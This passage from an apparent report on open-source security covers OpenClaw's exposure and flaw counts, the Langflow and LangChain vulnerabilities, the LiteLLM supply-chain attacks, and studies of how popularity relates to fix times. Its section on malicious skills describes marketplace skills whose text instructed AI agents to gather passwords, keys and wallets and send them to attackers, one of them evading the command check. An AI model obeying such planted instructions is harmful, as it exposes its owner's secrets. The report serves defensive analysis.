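By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Many owners changed this so they could reach their agent from elsewhere, or ran it on a rented server. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites reports from spring 2026 that about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 of them had serious security problems, and over 15,000 had a known flaw that let attackers run code on them remotely.

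About 3% of the 500,000 reachable installations were known to be directly exploitable, or roughly 15,000 machines on which a stranger could read the owner's files. The total alone is a poor measure of the danger, because a reachable installation may still require a password.

Owners were not responsible for every exposure. One CVE from March describes a component for controlling the Chrome browser that could become reachable from the network without the owner intending it. Neither the maintainers nor anyone else could remotely close off the installations that remained exposed, just as Log4j's maintainers could not replace old copies in other people's products.

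OpenClaw's code also spread to other products. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, part of a Chinese security company, used its own AI agent to examine OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, and reported 23 flaws, four of them in OpenClaw itself. One business product left its users exposed to a known flaw that let strangers skip the login, because its developers had not updated their copy of OpenClaw.

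### Malicious skills

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are mostly written instructions for doing a task. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. At the start of 2026, publishing required only a text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Attackers published skills with names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts. The skills contained instructions for the agent to find passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets and send them to the attackers. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and called it ClawHavoc. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one skill that attacked entirely through the text the model reads, so it bypassed the command check.

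Researchers have published several totals for malicious skills:

| Source of the count | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 1 February |
| Antiy, another security company | At least 1,184, from 12 accounts | | 5 February |
| Koi, later update | 824 | A larger marketplace | After the first audit |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) | 627 | 66,157 | 20 April |

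*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports both of Koi's figures. The totals differ because the marketplace grew, the project removed skills, and each group used its own test for malice. Koi found that 12% of skills were malicious, and the April study found about 1%. In April, researchers used a program to select 2,473 suspicious skills and confirmed that 627 were malicious, so their count leaves out any malicious skill the program missed. The lower percentage therefore does not prove that the marketplace became twelve times safer.

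The project removed most of the malicious skills that researchers found. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the marketplace, all with a warning label. But new ones kept arriving. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that stole data from Macs.

Xiong and Zhang found that the marketplace grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Of these, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no public sign that anyone had examined them. About 85% of the readable skills contained text suggesting access to things like files, commands or passwords, though many legitimate skills also need such access.

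The marketplace used three automated scanners, which disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two people judged 180 skills by hand, and their verdicts were weighted to represent a pool of 276. By this estimate, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed a closer look and the worst caught 22%. The pool was small and included only skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ for the whole marketplace.

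Scanners' false positives also created work. OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026), in which Steinberger gives his own account, says the team closed over 700 moderation issues in one month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

### Reports, advisories and CVE records

Published totals for OpenClaw's flaws range from about ten to more than a thousand because some count the reports sent to the maintainers, some count the advisories the maintainers published, and some count the CVE records, which often came weeks later. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) covers the dispute over the missing CVE identifiers, and *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) lists the CVE records that existed on 11 March.

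| Count | Total | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,142 | About mid-April | Steinberger |
| Reports received since 10 January | 1,309 | 30 April | OpenClaw |
| Reports closed as invalid | 746 | 30 April | OpenClaw |
| Advisories published | 73 | 16 February | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| Advisories published | 223 | 28 February | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| Advisories published | 255 | 10 March | Gooding |
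| Advisories published | 470 | 15 April | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| Advisories published | 535 | 30 April | OpenClaw |
| CVE records published | 81 | 11 March | *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* |

The figures are broadly consistent. In April, 535 published advisories and 746 rejected reports account for all but 28 of the 1,309 reports. In March, about a third of the advisories had a CVE. *ASTELD* gives only "10+" CVEs, possibly because a heading on the tracker's page gives 11, although the list underneath has 81 entries. Some databases also list the same flaw twice. Corgea, for example, has several entries marked as duplicates.

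CVE records fell behind GitHub advisories because a maintainer can publish an advisory in one step, while a CVE requires a request to an authorised organisation, formatted data and a wait. In late February VulnCheck, which is authorised to assign CVEs, asked to do so for 170 OpenClaw advisories that had none. One maintainer it contacted did not answer, and another wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks," meaning GitHub's own advisories. MITRE rejected the bulk request because its rules covered single vulnerabilities, not whole projects.

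VulnCheck assigned CVEs anyway, including at least one of the 46 records published on 5 March, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. It was still assigning them in June. The fixed versions that the tracker lists for those 46 records run from 2026.2.1 to 2026.2.15. If the version numbers match the release dates, as they seem to have done then, the CVEs appeared 18 to 32 days after the fixes. The delays continued into April. A German government warning about OpenClaw, dated 6 April, got its first CVE numbers two weeks later, according to the copy held by CIRCL (2026).

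This delay did not affect owners who always installed the latest version, but companies whose scanners recognise only CVEs got no warning from them about old installations. GitHub's alerts were not a reliable substitute, because they cover only advisories that GitHub has reviewed. Gooding cites a study that found GitHub had reviewed about 8% of 288,000 advisories.

### How the maintainers caught up

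In the talk, Steinberger said many reports seemed to come from AI agents, few included a useful fix, and volunteers struggled to keep up. He credited engineers from companies, especially NVIDIA, with helping review reports and strengthen the code. Tencent later provided full-time maintainers for security and the marketplace. OpenAI gave the project access to its models and to a tool that searches code for flaws. The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, with support from Microsoft, trained several maintainers.

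Steinberger thinks a written trust model helped most with triage. Under this model, each agent serves one trusted person, and anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. The maintainers could reject claims such as "the agent runs commands" by pointing to the document, as curl and Log4j do. Of the 109 reports rated critical by 30 April, they closed 95 as invalid, so reporters' severity ratings were almost useless for deciding what to read first.

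The team also reduced the number of dependencies by moving features out of the core program into optional plugins. It did this partly because the attack on Axios had reached OpenClaw through a dependency, although the project did not use Axios directly. The team began running automated tests on every pull request, and a second person joined Steinberger in making releases. Fixing things quickly also caused problems. Steinberger writes that some security changes broke features for ordinary users, and OpenClaw's list of his posts, *Peter Steinberger*, includes one about a "rough week" around two releases in late April.

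Maintainers use AI tools to sort issues and review code, but Steinberger said that people still had to inspect security reports because the tools could not settle every case. He also opposes accepting contributions automatically, since an agent cannot determine which changes suit the project. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that the maintainers often correct a pull request themselves instead of sending it back.

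A project that grows this fast has to decide whom to trust before anyone has a long record. Jia Tan worked on xz for over a year before gaining merge rights, but OpenClaw needed maintainers within weeks. The project gave contributors badges for merged pull requests as a sign of trust, and strangers soon copied other people's pull requests to earn badges. The maintainers now put more weight on evidence of work, such as screenshots of tests and the contributor's conversation with their coding agent. They also recruited people from several companies, partly to keep OpenAI from seeming to control the project. Someone with an employer may still be dishonest, but would find it harder to keep up an invented identity like Tan's.

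Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February and announced that the project would move to an independent foundation. In April, banking formalities were still holding it up. The foundation opened in July with the project's first full-time team, and Red Hat announced in September that it was also a sponsor (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). A foundation can pay people to do the work that volunteers avoid, but this one opened five months after it was announced, when the worst of the flood had passed.

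### How quickly fixes arrived

There seems to be no published median for OpenClaw's time from report to fix, but the April totals allow a rough estimate. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of open reports divided by the number that arrive each day. Between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 reports arrived per day, and 28 were still open at the end, which gives an average wait of a little over two days. If arrivals had fallen to six a day by then, the average wait would be just under five days.

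This is very fast compared with the medians of 36 to 45 days that Lbath and colleagues give for outside reports to Google's Chrome browser in 2026. But it is too flattering, because most of OpenClaw's reports were invalid and many could be closed in minutes. Real flaws must have taken longer. The team may also have cleared its queue shortly before publishing the numbers. In late February, the maintainers published another 150 advisories while they were still merging fixes for the first 73.

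The rate of new advisories fell from about 12 a day in late February to about four a day in late April. Steinberger attributes the drop to stronger code, but researchers may also have found the easiest flaws first or lost interest. Pull requests also peaked in March.

An audit gives better evidence than the number of reports because the same experts examine the whole program. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited OpenClaw as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. It confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high in severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The maintainers fixed every flaw that needed action. Lbath and colleagues found that 24% of the 2,118 flaws reported across the whole programme had been fixed by November. OpenClaw's better result suggests that by the autumn its maintainers could handle reports that experts had already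 checked.

### Were the maintainers careless?

The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute argues that OpenClaw's developers put features first and relied on AI-written code, which tends to work but not withstand attacks. The flaws support part of this, since developers who planned security for the whole program would probably not have written 15 separate checks on who may give the agent orders. In September, Trail of Bits still found that some permission checks did not match what the agent did afterwards.

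Steinberger replies that many critics attacked uses the project never promised to protect. His main example is *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents. He says they had switched off its protections and given it wide access to the machine, then presented the results as normal behaviour. Some official advisories also assume that the attacker has unusual access. GitLab lists a flaw that let an attacker with the gateway's password read files outside the intended folder, but someone with that password could often ask the agent for the file.

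The reply is convincing for most of the 746 rejected reports. It does not cover the link that stole the owner's token or the skills that stole passwords, since both harmed people who used OpenClaw as intended. It is also weak for the messaging adapters, because the project offered a list of approved senders as a promise that nobody else could give the agent orders, and that promise failed on several platforms.

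Steinberger wrote in the spring that companies were running OpenClaw in production. Version 2.0, released in August, lets several people share one agent, so flaws that harm people who share one are now harder to dismiss. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the new version includes a sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off by default, and that the program stores passwords without encryption.

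It would be unfair to blame Steinberger for publishing an experiment without a security team in November 2025, when hardly anyone used it. The team's decisions after January are easier to criticise. The project had published its first 73 advisories by mid-February, but its monthly commits kept rising until May, though some of them were fixes. Adding features more slowly for a few months was the only way to reduce the gap without new maintainers, and the team did not do this.

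Serious flaws continued to appear after the audit. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in the Slack adapter, which failed to check users' permissions. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) warned companies about the access their employees' agents have.

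## Three tools for building AI agents: Langflow, LangChain and LiteLLM

OpenClaw began as one developer's weekend project, so its security trouble might not be typical of agent software. Langflow, LangChain and LiteLLM are a useful comparison because developers build agents with them and each has a company with paid staff behind it. Between April 2025 and October 2026, two flaws let strangers run code on Langflow servers, LangChain fixed a critical flaw in how it stores data, and attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM.

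### What the tools do and who looks after them

Langflow lets developers assemble an agent from ready-made components in a visual editor. It belongs to IBM, which bought its previous owner, DataStax, in 2025. LangChain, developed by a start-up of the same name, is a Python and JavaScript library for connecting language models to tools and data. LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 models in the format OpenAI uses. Companies can also run it as a proxy, a server that handles all their AI traffic and stores the keys to their accounts with the model providers.

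LiteLLM has the clearest growth figures. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports over 95 million downloads a month in March 2026, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports 480 million since the project began in 2023. One month at the March rate is about a fifth of that total, so most of the growth was recent. Langflow had more than 145,000 GitHub stars in March 2026, though neither stars nor downloads measure the number of users.

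Y Combinator, one of LiteLLM's investors, lists ten employees and eight open jobs on its undated page *LiteLLM*. Altss, an investor database, lists only one funding round for the company, of $1.6 million, on its own *LiteLLM* page. Langflow and LangChain do not seem to publish how many people can merge changes.

### Langflow's two unprotected endpoints

Langflow users can write their own components in Python, so the server has to run code that people send it. This is safe only if strangers cannot reach the part that runs the code.

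Before version 1.3.0, Langflow did not require a login for the endpoint that checked whether a user's code was valid. An endpoint is an address on a server that accepts requests from other programs. The check used `exec()`, a Python function that runs text as code. Python works out a function's default values as soon as it reads the definition, so an attacker could hide a command in a default value and the check would run it. GCVE (2025) credits Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai with finding the flaw and dates its publication to 7 April 2025. Four weeks later, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*.

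A similar flaw became public in March 2026. Owners can make a Langflow project, called a flow, public so that visitors can use it without an account. When a visitor's request included its own flow data, the server built that flow instead of the owner's and ran any Python in it. Briefly's *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* reports that the code reached the same `exec()` call as in 2025. VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* adds that nothing isolated this code from the rest of the server, and that version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw.

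GCVE classifies the 2025 flaw as a missing login. Adding a login closes that endpoint but leaves every other route to `exec()` open. A login could not have solved the 2026 problem, because public flows are meant to work without one. The fix was to stop accepting flow data from visitors. After the first report, somebody could have listed every endpoint that leads to `exec()` and checked who could reach each one. That is a limited job for someone who knows the code, and Langflow had eleven months to do it. It is not publicly known whether the developers looked and missed the public-flow route or never looked.

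SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) describes attacks on the security company Sysdig's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. The first attempt came within 20 hours of disclosure, and an attacker first stole data shortly before 25 hours. Very few users update that fast, even with Dependabot.

Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack across all software had not changed noticeably by late 2026, so the fast attack on Langflow does not establish a trend. Langflow's flaw was unusually easy to exploit because an attacker needed only a single web request and no password.

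### LangChain's saved data

Programs built with LangChain often save a conversation or an agent's state and reload it later. LangChain saves each of its own objects as a dictionary (a list of named values) marked with the key `lc`. When it reloads the data, it turns anything with that key back into an object. But the saving functions did not check whether ordinary user data already contained the key.

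Suppose an agent stores order details sent by a customer's program, and the customer includes a dictionary marked `lc` that refers to a secret by name. LangChain saves the dictionary as ordinary data. When reloading it, LangChain treats it as one of its own objects and fills in the secret's value, such as the company's key for a paid AI service. If the agent then repeats the order details to the customer, the customer has the key.

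OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Sources differ on the worst outcome. The project's own advisory, copied in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, mentions the theft of secrets in its title, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* warns that an attacker might run code and rates the flaw critical for Red Hat's products. According to Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665*, the JavaScript version had the same mistake, with a score of 8.6.

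LangChain handled the publication well. According to GCVE, GitHub reserved a CVE identifier on 22 December 2025 and published the record the next day, with links to fixed releases for both the old and new version lines. Users of the older line could get the fix without moving to a new major version, and company scanners could recognise the flaw at once, whereas OpenClaw's users sometimes waited weeks for a CVE. But the record came out two days before Christmas, a bad time to ask companies to update. The public record also omits the date LangChain received the report, so readers cannot tell from it how long the fix took.

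Nobody seems to have published a count of the projects that depended on the affected package, `langchain-core`, at the time. Such a count exists for LiteLLM because an attack in March 2026 prompted people to make one.

### How a security scanner compromised LiteLLM

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to the security company Integrity360, an AI bot stole a GitHub token from Trivy's repository in late February 2026 by abusing a badly configured automated job. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used access left over from that theft to distribute a version of Trivy that stole passwords and keys.

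LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build system, which tests and packages each release. JFrog found that the build script always installed the newest version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, gives two further causes: all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read the token for publishing to PyPI.

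On 24 March the attackers used that token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so nobody could have noticed the attack by reviewing the project's changes. Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to publish xz, while TeamPCP got the same right at LiteLLM within five days of tampering with Trivy.

Both versions collected cloud passwords, server login keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even during installation, while the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the proxy. A bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which led to its discovery. The xz backdoor was also discovered because of its author's mistakes.

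FutureSearch reported in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion where users were trying to warn others, marking it "not planned", and that hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's account.

### Downloads and victims in March

Published figures for the attack differ. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The rates are similar, at about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so most of the disagreement is about when the versions were removed. PyPI's time is more credible because PyPI removed them itself. It received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after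 the upload, which is later than FutureSearch's removal time.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. The rest were pinned to one exact version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. Other users may have received them indirectly, through a package that depends on LiteLLM, such as an agent framework, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM adds that customers who ran the official proxy image were safe because its builders had pinned the dependencies.

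The first company to confirm a break-in was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for clients such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including passport scans. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had reached 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines. SC Media notes that the estimate is a reconstruction of who was exposed and needs independent checking.

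Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign that compromised LiteLLM to a second PyPI package, telnyx, three days later. PyPI explains that attackers use the keys they steal from one developer to publish malicious versions of that developer's packages, then use those versions to steal keys from other developers.

PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious releases, but it would also have kept Langflow's users on the vulnerable version when attacks began after 20 hours. Dependabot and a similar tool skip the cooldown for security updates, which helps if the maintainers publish an advisory with the fix.

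### The second attack in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system in six days, with separate environments for tests, scans and publishing. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code, brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate, and advertised for a security engineer. By October it had a director of security, Oliver Jensen. The next attack bypassed these defences.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang and Jensen, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental product that ran coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The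 agents needed a token to propose changes, and the company had given them one that belonged to the owner of all its repositories.

With that token the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approves it. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release, because it wanted to publish more often. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. Two approvals only help if they come from two people, and the review rule OpenSSL adopted after Heartbleed has the same weakness.

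| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | A malicious scanner read the publishing token | A leaked key that nobody had cancelled |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Organisations that confirmed a break-in | Mercor, in the first week | None in the first five days |

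The October download count comes from the security company Wiz, quoted in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon accounts could use within about four and a half hours of the upload. Criminals run AI services on such accounts and leave the owners to pay. Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. The October attacker has not been identified.

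### Counts across many projects

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to comparing agent frameworks, though it covers the wider group of software that refers to language models. It collected 295 GitHub advisories through a keyword search and classified 100 of them by hand, using a standard list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The packages mostly had conventional weaknesses. The advisories had no standard way to record whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the model, so a security team cannot easily pick out those cases.

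The cases here fit that finding. Langflow lacked a login, LangChain trusted saved data, and many of OpenClaw's flaws were faulty checks on who had sent a message. Developers have known about these kinds of flaws for decades, but they do more harm in a program that, like OpenClaw, holds passwords and can run commands.

The sample comes from a keyword search of published advisories, so it misses advisories that never mention language models and flaws that nobody has reported. A project whose maintainers publish advisories carefully will also look worse than one whose maintainers publish none. The study left measuring the time from report to fix for later work, and nobody else seems to have measured it across agent frameworks. Lbath and colleagues found that this time barely changed in 2026, but they looked at software of all kinds.

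### Did company money close the gap?

Money helped after something had gone wrong. LiteLLM was able to pause releases for six days, hire investigators and replace its build system, which would have been very hard for volunteers with other jobs. It later paid for an external review by Trail of Bits, the company that audited OpenClaw. Its blog lists 38 security fixes and 317 bug fixes in the July update.

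The same blog suggests where much of the effort went. Between February and late November 2026, 38 posts announced support for a new AI model on the day of its release, and about twenty dealt mainly with security. This is weak evidence about working hours, because companies post what they want to advertise and adding a model may take an afternoon. But it shows the commercial pressure. Customers have a reason to try a competitor if a gateway cannot reach a new model on its first day, while few notice when somebody cancels an old key.

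The October attack is stronger evidence, because the leaked key gave access to an experimental product and the attacker benefited from a rule the company had relaxed to release faster. Without the agent platform, that key would not have existed. A company with ten employees and one product might have made a similar mistake, but it would have had fewer systems to track.

Security work also took up the team's time. On 6 October LiteLLM finished fixing a critical flaw that let strangers take control of proxies running under a paid licence. It gave the fix to those customers first, through a private registry, and published it on 27 October. LiteLLM (2026) reports that staff had to build, test and publish each release twice, and that for three weeks the people in charge of releases did little except adapt fixes to older versions. The embargo ran a week longer than planned because some customers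 were hard to reach. During this period the company also relaxed its approval rule, and the attacker published version 1.107.0.

There is less evidence on Langflow and LangChain. IBM has far more money than LiteLLM, yet Langflow's second flaw led to the same `exec()` call as its first. LangChain published its fix properly, but one flaw is not enough to show whether its staff keep up with everything else.

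LiteLLM made the private registry permanent on 12 November. It argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from the published fix, so customers need time to update first. Using the private registry in October did not harm free users, because the flaw affected only paid installations. But if a flaw were in the shared code, free users would run the vulnerable version for weeks after a fix existed, and any customer with access to the registry could leak the fix. The company says it is considering how to include free users.

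## Whether popular projects are less secure: studies of many projects

The projects described so far are a poor sample of popular software, because most of them became well known when something went wrong. A widely used library that two people maintain for 20 years without trouble is unlikely to be written about. Even Walden's careful study of OpenSSL covers only one project, which had a crisis. Studies of thousands of projects avoid much of this problem, and they find only a weak link between popularity and slow fixes. However, none of them measures whether a project has enough maintainers for how widely it is used.

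### Fix times in the Maven registry

Rabbi, Champa and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Clock*, examined more than 14 million versions of 658,078 Java libraries. Only 1,411 libraries, about 0.2%, had a known vulnerability in any version. They measured the popularity of each of these 1,411 by how many other package versions depended on it over a year, giving more weight to the library's recent versions. They compared this popularity with the average time the library took to fix its flaws.

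The rank correlation was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, so more popular libraries tended to take slightly longer to fix flaws. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small, with popularity accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the ranking of fix times (0.13 squared). The paper concludes that popular libraries fix flaws faster, but its own analysis shows the opposite.

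The result may not hold for the most heavily used libraries. Rabbi and colleagues removed 210 outliers, which probably included libraries with thousands of dependents, and about 72% of the cases had a popularity score of five or less.

The study also measured time from a library's first release containing the flaw, which is usually long before anyone knew about it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) summarises earlier research that measured from a later point and found very different results.

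| Sample | Clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Java libraries, critical flaws | First release with the flaw | Fixed after 1,433 days on average |
| Java libraries, low-severity flaws | First release with the flaw | Fixed after 1,662 days on average |
| 269 npm packages | Report of the flaw | Fixed after 11 days on average |
| 3,094 vulnerabilities | Public disclosure | 26.4% still unpatched after 30 days |
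| 1,396 reports on Python packages | Public disclosure | 41% fixed only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months |

Overwork among maintainers mainly lengthens the time between a report and its fix, which is a small part of the Java figures. If a flaw stays hidden for four years and the maintainers then fix it in 30 days, the total is 1,491 days. If the fix takes 120 days, four times as long, the total rises only 6%, to 1,581 days. Even a severe shortage of maintainer time could therefore be almost undetectable in this kind of data.

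Slow responses can have other causes too. Ayala and colleagues found that some maintainers of projects with a published vulnerability ignored reports altogether.

Rabbi and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link with release frequency. Libraries that released new versions more often fixed flaws sooner, with a correlation of −0.25. Some of this correlation comes from the method, since a library that publishes one version a year cannot record a fix time of less than a year. They tested popularity and release frequency separately, so the study does not show how the two work together.

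### Lifespans across ten languages

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) covers 31,267 vulnerability reports, dated from 2017 to January 2025, on 14,675 packages in ten programming languages. The average lifespan of a flaw, measured from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one, rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days, or about 85%, though another passage in the paper gives 95%. The number of vulnerable packages also grew by more than 90% a year, while the registries grew by about 25%.

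The study had no measure of each package's popularity and compared whole registries over time, so it cannot show whether a popular package is less secure than an obscure one. It was also meant to measure the time from disclosure to fix, but many reports had no reliable disclosure date and some fixes were older than the date listed.

Akhavani and colleagues suggest that longer lifespans may mean that security is declining. But the average lifespan can also rise because people are finding older flaws. A flaw introduced in 2010 has a lifespan of seven years if it is fixed in 2017 and fourteen if it is fixed in 2024. Worse code or more searching could also explain the rise in reports, and the lifespans do not show which one does.

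Their comparison of registries also gives little evidence that frequent releases shorten a flaw's life. Packages on RubyGems, the Ruby registry, were among the most frequently updated, yet their flaws lasted the longest, 1,473 days on average. Flaws in packages on Rust's registry lasted the shortest, 847 days on average.

Both studies probably overstate how long flaws last. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), which found that flaws typically went undetected for about four years, explains why. Advisories often list every version up to a certain number as affected because nobody has checked when the flaw entered the code. Counting from the first of those versions makes the flaw look older than it is.

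### Projects that suddenly drew attention

*Herding a Deluge of Good Samaritans* (Maldeniya, Budak and colleagues, 2020) provides the nearest direct evidence on a sudden gap between a project's use and its maintainers' capacity. Appearing on GitHub's page of projects with fast-growing activity brings a wave of visitors. The researchers recorded the page every three hours for seven months, from June 2018 to January 2019, and found 1,107 cases in which a project reached the top five.

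These projects were already growing, so just comparing them before and after would have mixed that growth with the effect of the page. For each case, the researchers picked five projects that had gained stars and copies at a similar rate in the previous week but never appeared on the page. They removed the activity of automated accounts and compared the 30 days before with the 30 days after. The last column of the table shows how the change in the listed projects differed from the change in the comparison projects.

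| Measure | Change in listed projects | Difference from comparison projects |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | +107% | +237% |
| Outsiders who did more than star or copy the project | about +50% | a larger increase |
| Issues opened by outsiders | +25% | a larger increase |
| Pull requests from outsiders | +5% | a larger increase |
| Files edited per outsider | −37% | −10% |
| Time until a member answered an issue | +30% | a larger increase |
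| Time until a member answered a pull request | +42% | a larger increase |
| Changes submitted by members | −38% | −42% |

Many more people arrived, but each did less. Members (people with special rights in the project) spent more time answering and closing other people's requests and wrote less code. They took longer to give a first answer but were about as efficient as the comparison group at closing requests. The number of pull requests they accepted rose by 12%, no different from the comparison group, so Maldeniya and colleagues did not find that the attention led members to accept more outside code.

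Part of the fall in members' own work may be unrelated to the visitors. Developers often work hard to finish a release, the release attracts attention, and then they slow down. Maldeniya and colleagues explain a drop in automated tasks this way. The explanation could also apply to code changes, because they matched the projects on attention but not on development work.

The study did not measure code quality or security, and it covered only 30 days. If responses to security reports slowed by the same proportion as responses to ordinary issues, a ten-day wait would have become thirteen days. That delay is small compared with the years a flaw usually stays hidden, but it matters if an attacker also knows about the flaw.

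OpenClaw's growth was much more extreme, and it brought a different kind of work. In 2018, most newcomers asked questions or reported bugs, and pull requests barely increased. By 2026, coding agents had made pull requests easy to produce, and OpenClaw received thousands in a single month. Reviewing code takes longer than answering a question, so the 2018 figures probably understate the strain on a project that becomes popular now.

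### Do many eyes find the flaws?

The best-known argument that popularity helps security comes from Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. People who read and test a program know different things, so the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them will easily spot a given bug. The opposing argument is that when too many people work on the same code, they misunderstand each other and introduce mistakes.

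In *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), Meneely and Williams counted how many developers had changed each file in the Linux kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 and checked which files later needed a security fix. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) reports that files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely as the rest to have a vulnerability. Vulnerable files were rare, so most files changed by that many developers still had no known vulnerability.

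In the 2011 thesis *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely repeated the analysis on PHP and on Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

| Project | Files studied | Developers | Files with a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 10,454 | 557 | 284 (2.7%) |
| PHP | 776 | 84 | 44 (5.7%) |
| Wireshark | 2,541 | 19 | 67 (2.6%) |

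In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers than other files. According to slides by Williams (2020), files with six or more developers were four times as likely to be vulnerable. The pattern did not hold between projects, since the Linux kernel had 29 times as many developers as Wireshark but almost the same share of vulnerable files. Three projects are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that a result about files may not apply to whole projects.

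The finding also does not show that extra developers cause flaws. More developers work on files that are large, change often or handle input from outside, and such files would have more flaws whoever worked on them. In the study, files with more changes were also more often vulnerable. Raymond's argument concerns everyone who reads, tests or uses the code, but the study counted only people who changed it. The study also found that files shared by groups of developers who otherwise worked apart were more often vulnerable, which supports Raymond if safety comes from people comparing what they know.

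Some parts of a project also get more review than others. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) points out that developers are more likely to review code that people often run or at least compile. A project can therefore have millions of users and still contain parts that almost nobody reads. Few users needed OpenSSL's heartbeat code or Log4j's JNDI lookup, though both were part of popular software.

### How long flaws stay hidden

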